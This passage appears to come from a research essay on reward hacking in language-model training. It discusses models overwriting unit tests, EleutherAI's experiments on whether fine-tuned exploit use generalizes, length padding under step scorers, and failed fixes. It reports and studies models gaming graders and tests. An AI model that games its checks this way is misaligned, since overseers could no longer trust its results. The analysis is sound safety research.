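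Leaving the flagged answers out of the update worked slightly less well than penalising them. Even with a perfect monitor, the hacking rate reached 0.9%. The researchers suggest that related behaviour persisted, since correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the update and became more common. A filter that removes only truncated answers could have the same problem, because padded answers that finish just below the length limit would stay in the update.

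### Whether one exploit makes others likelier

In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, tests whether learned exploits generalize to new ones. The group assembled about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether the solution really works.

The group fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Only GPT-OSS became much more inclined to use new exploits unasked after fine-tuning.

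Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. It also gave them worked examples of cheating, whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to discover exploits for itself.

EleutherAI had first tried reinforcement learning with Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Across many variations, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. A catalogue of hacks would omit negative results like these. They seem to conflict with *Steering RL Training*, where a smaller Qwen3 model learned to hack in every run. A likely explanation is that the LeetCode problems in that paper all had the same loophole, so the model could succeed by repeating one trick. EleutherAI's problems had many different loopholes, and the group suspects that Qwen3 models tend not to carry hacking from one problem to the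 next.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking "highly generalizable". *Steering RL Training* cites work in which learning to hack rewards led to broader misalignment, meaning bad behaviour outside the original task. EleutherAI's results suggest that how much reward hacking generalizes depends heavily on the model.

Neither of the two coding experiments included a length exploit, so they provide no direct evidence on whether a model that has learned to pad is more likely to cheat in other ways. There is some reason to expect padding to lead to other cheating less than overwriting tests does. Overwriting a test is a distinct action aimed at the grader, and a model could learn to treat other graders the same way. Padding can emerge from many small changes in the probability of stopping, without the model connecting them to a grader.

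A direct test would train two models with the same step scorer, one on the sum of the scores and one on the lowest score, and compare how often each uses EleutherAI's exploits without being asked. The nearest existing result is in *side effects of length penalty in rl*, which reports an increase in shortcuts, but under pressure toward shorter outputs.

### An engineering defect or an early warning

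One view is that length drift is an ordinary design mistake. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a reward matching the real task is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and hard to learn from. Experts therefore replace it with more frequent rewards, which they typically design through ad hoc trial and error. Such a process is likely to produce errors, but they can be simple to fix once someone has found the cause. Cheng and colleagues kept the same scorer but used the minimum of its scores instead of the sum, which prevented the early collapse.

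*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that reward hacking in large models is no longer a collection of local bugs, because developers have to compress complex human values into a single score or a right-or-wrong verdict, and the models can reason about how they are evaluated. Krakovna and colleagues add that better algorithms make precise rewards more important, because a strong optimiser can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

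Padding is poor evidence for the claims about capability because it needs no reasoning about evaluation and appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, just as looping appeared in simple gridworld agents. More capable models may find subtler filler, but weak models would also be rewarded for adding filler.

Attempted repairs also support the warning. Minimum scoring eventually led to replies such as "Thank you.", averaging led a model to split simple arithmetic into tiny steps, and penalties on length led to short wrong answers. Each failure has its own engineering explanation, but all three fit the result of Skalse and colleagues that almost any imperfect proxy leaves some way to score higher while doing worse. They also make it risky to assume that the next correction will be enough.

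Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and then validating that policy before deployment. For length drift, this means checking the trained model's accuracy and reading some of its answers.
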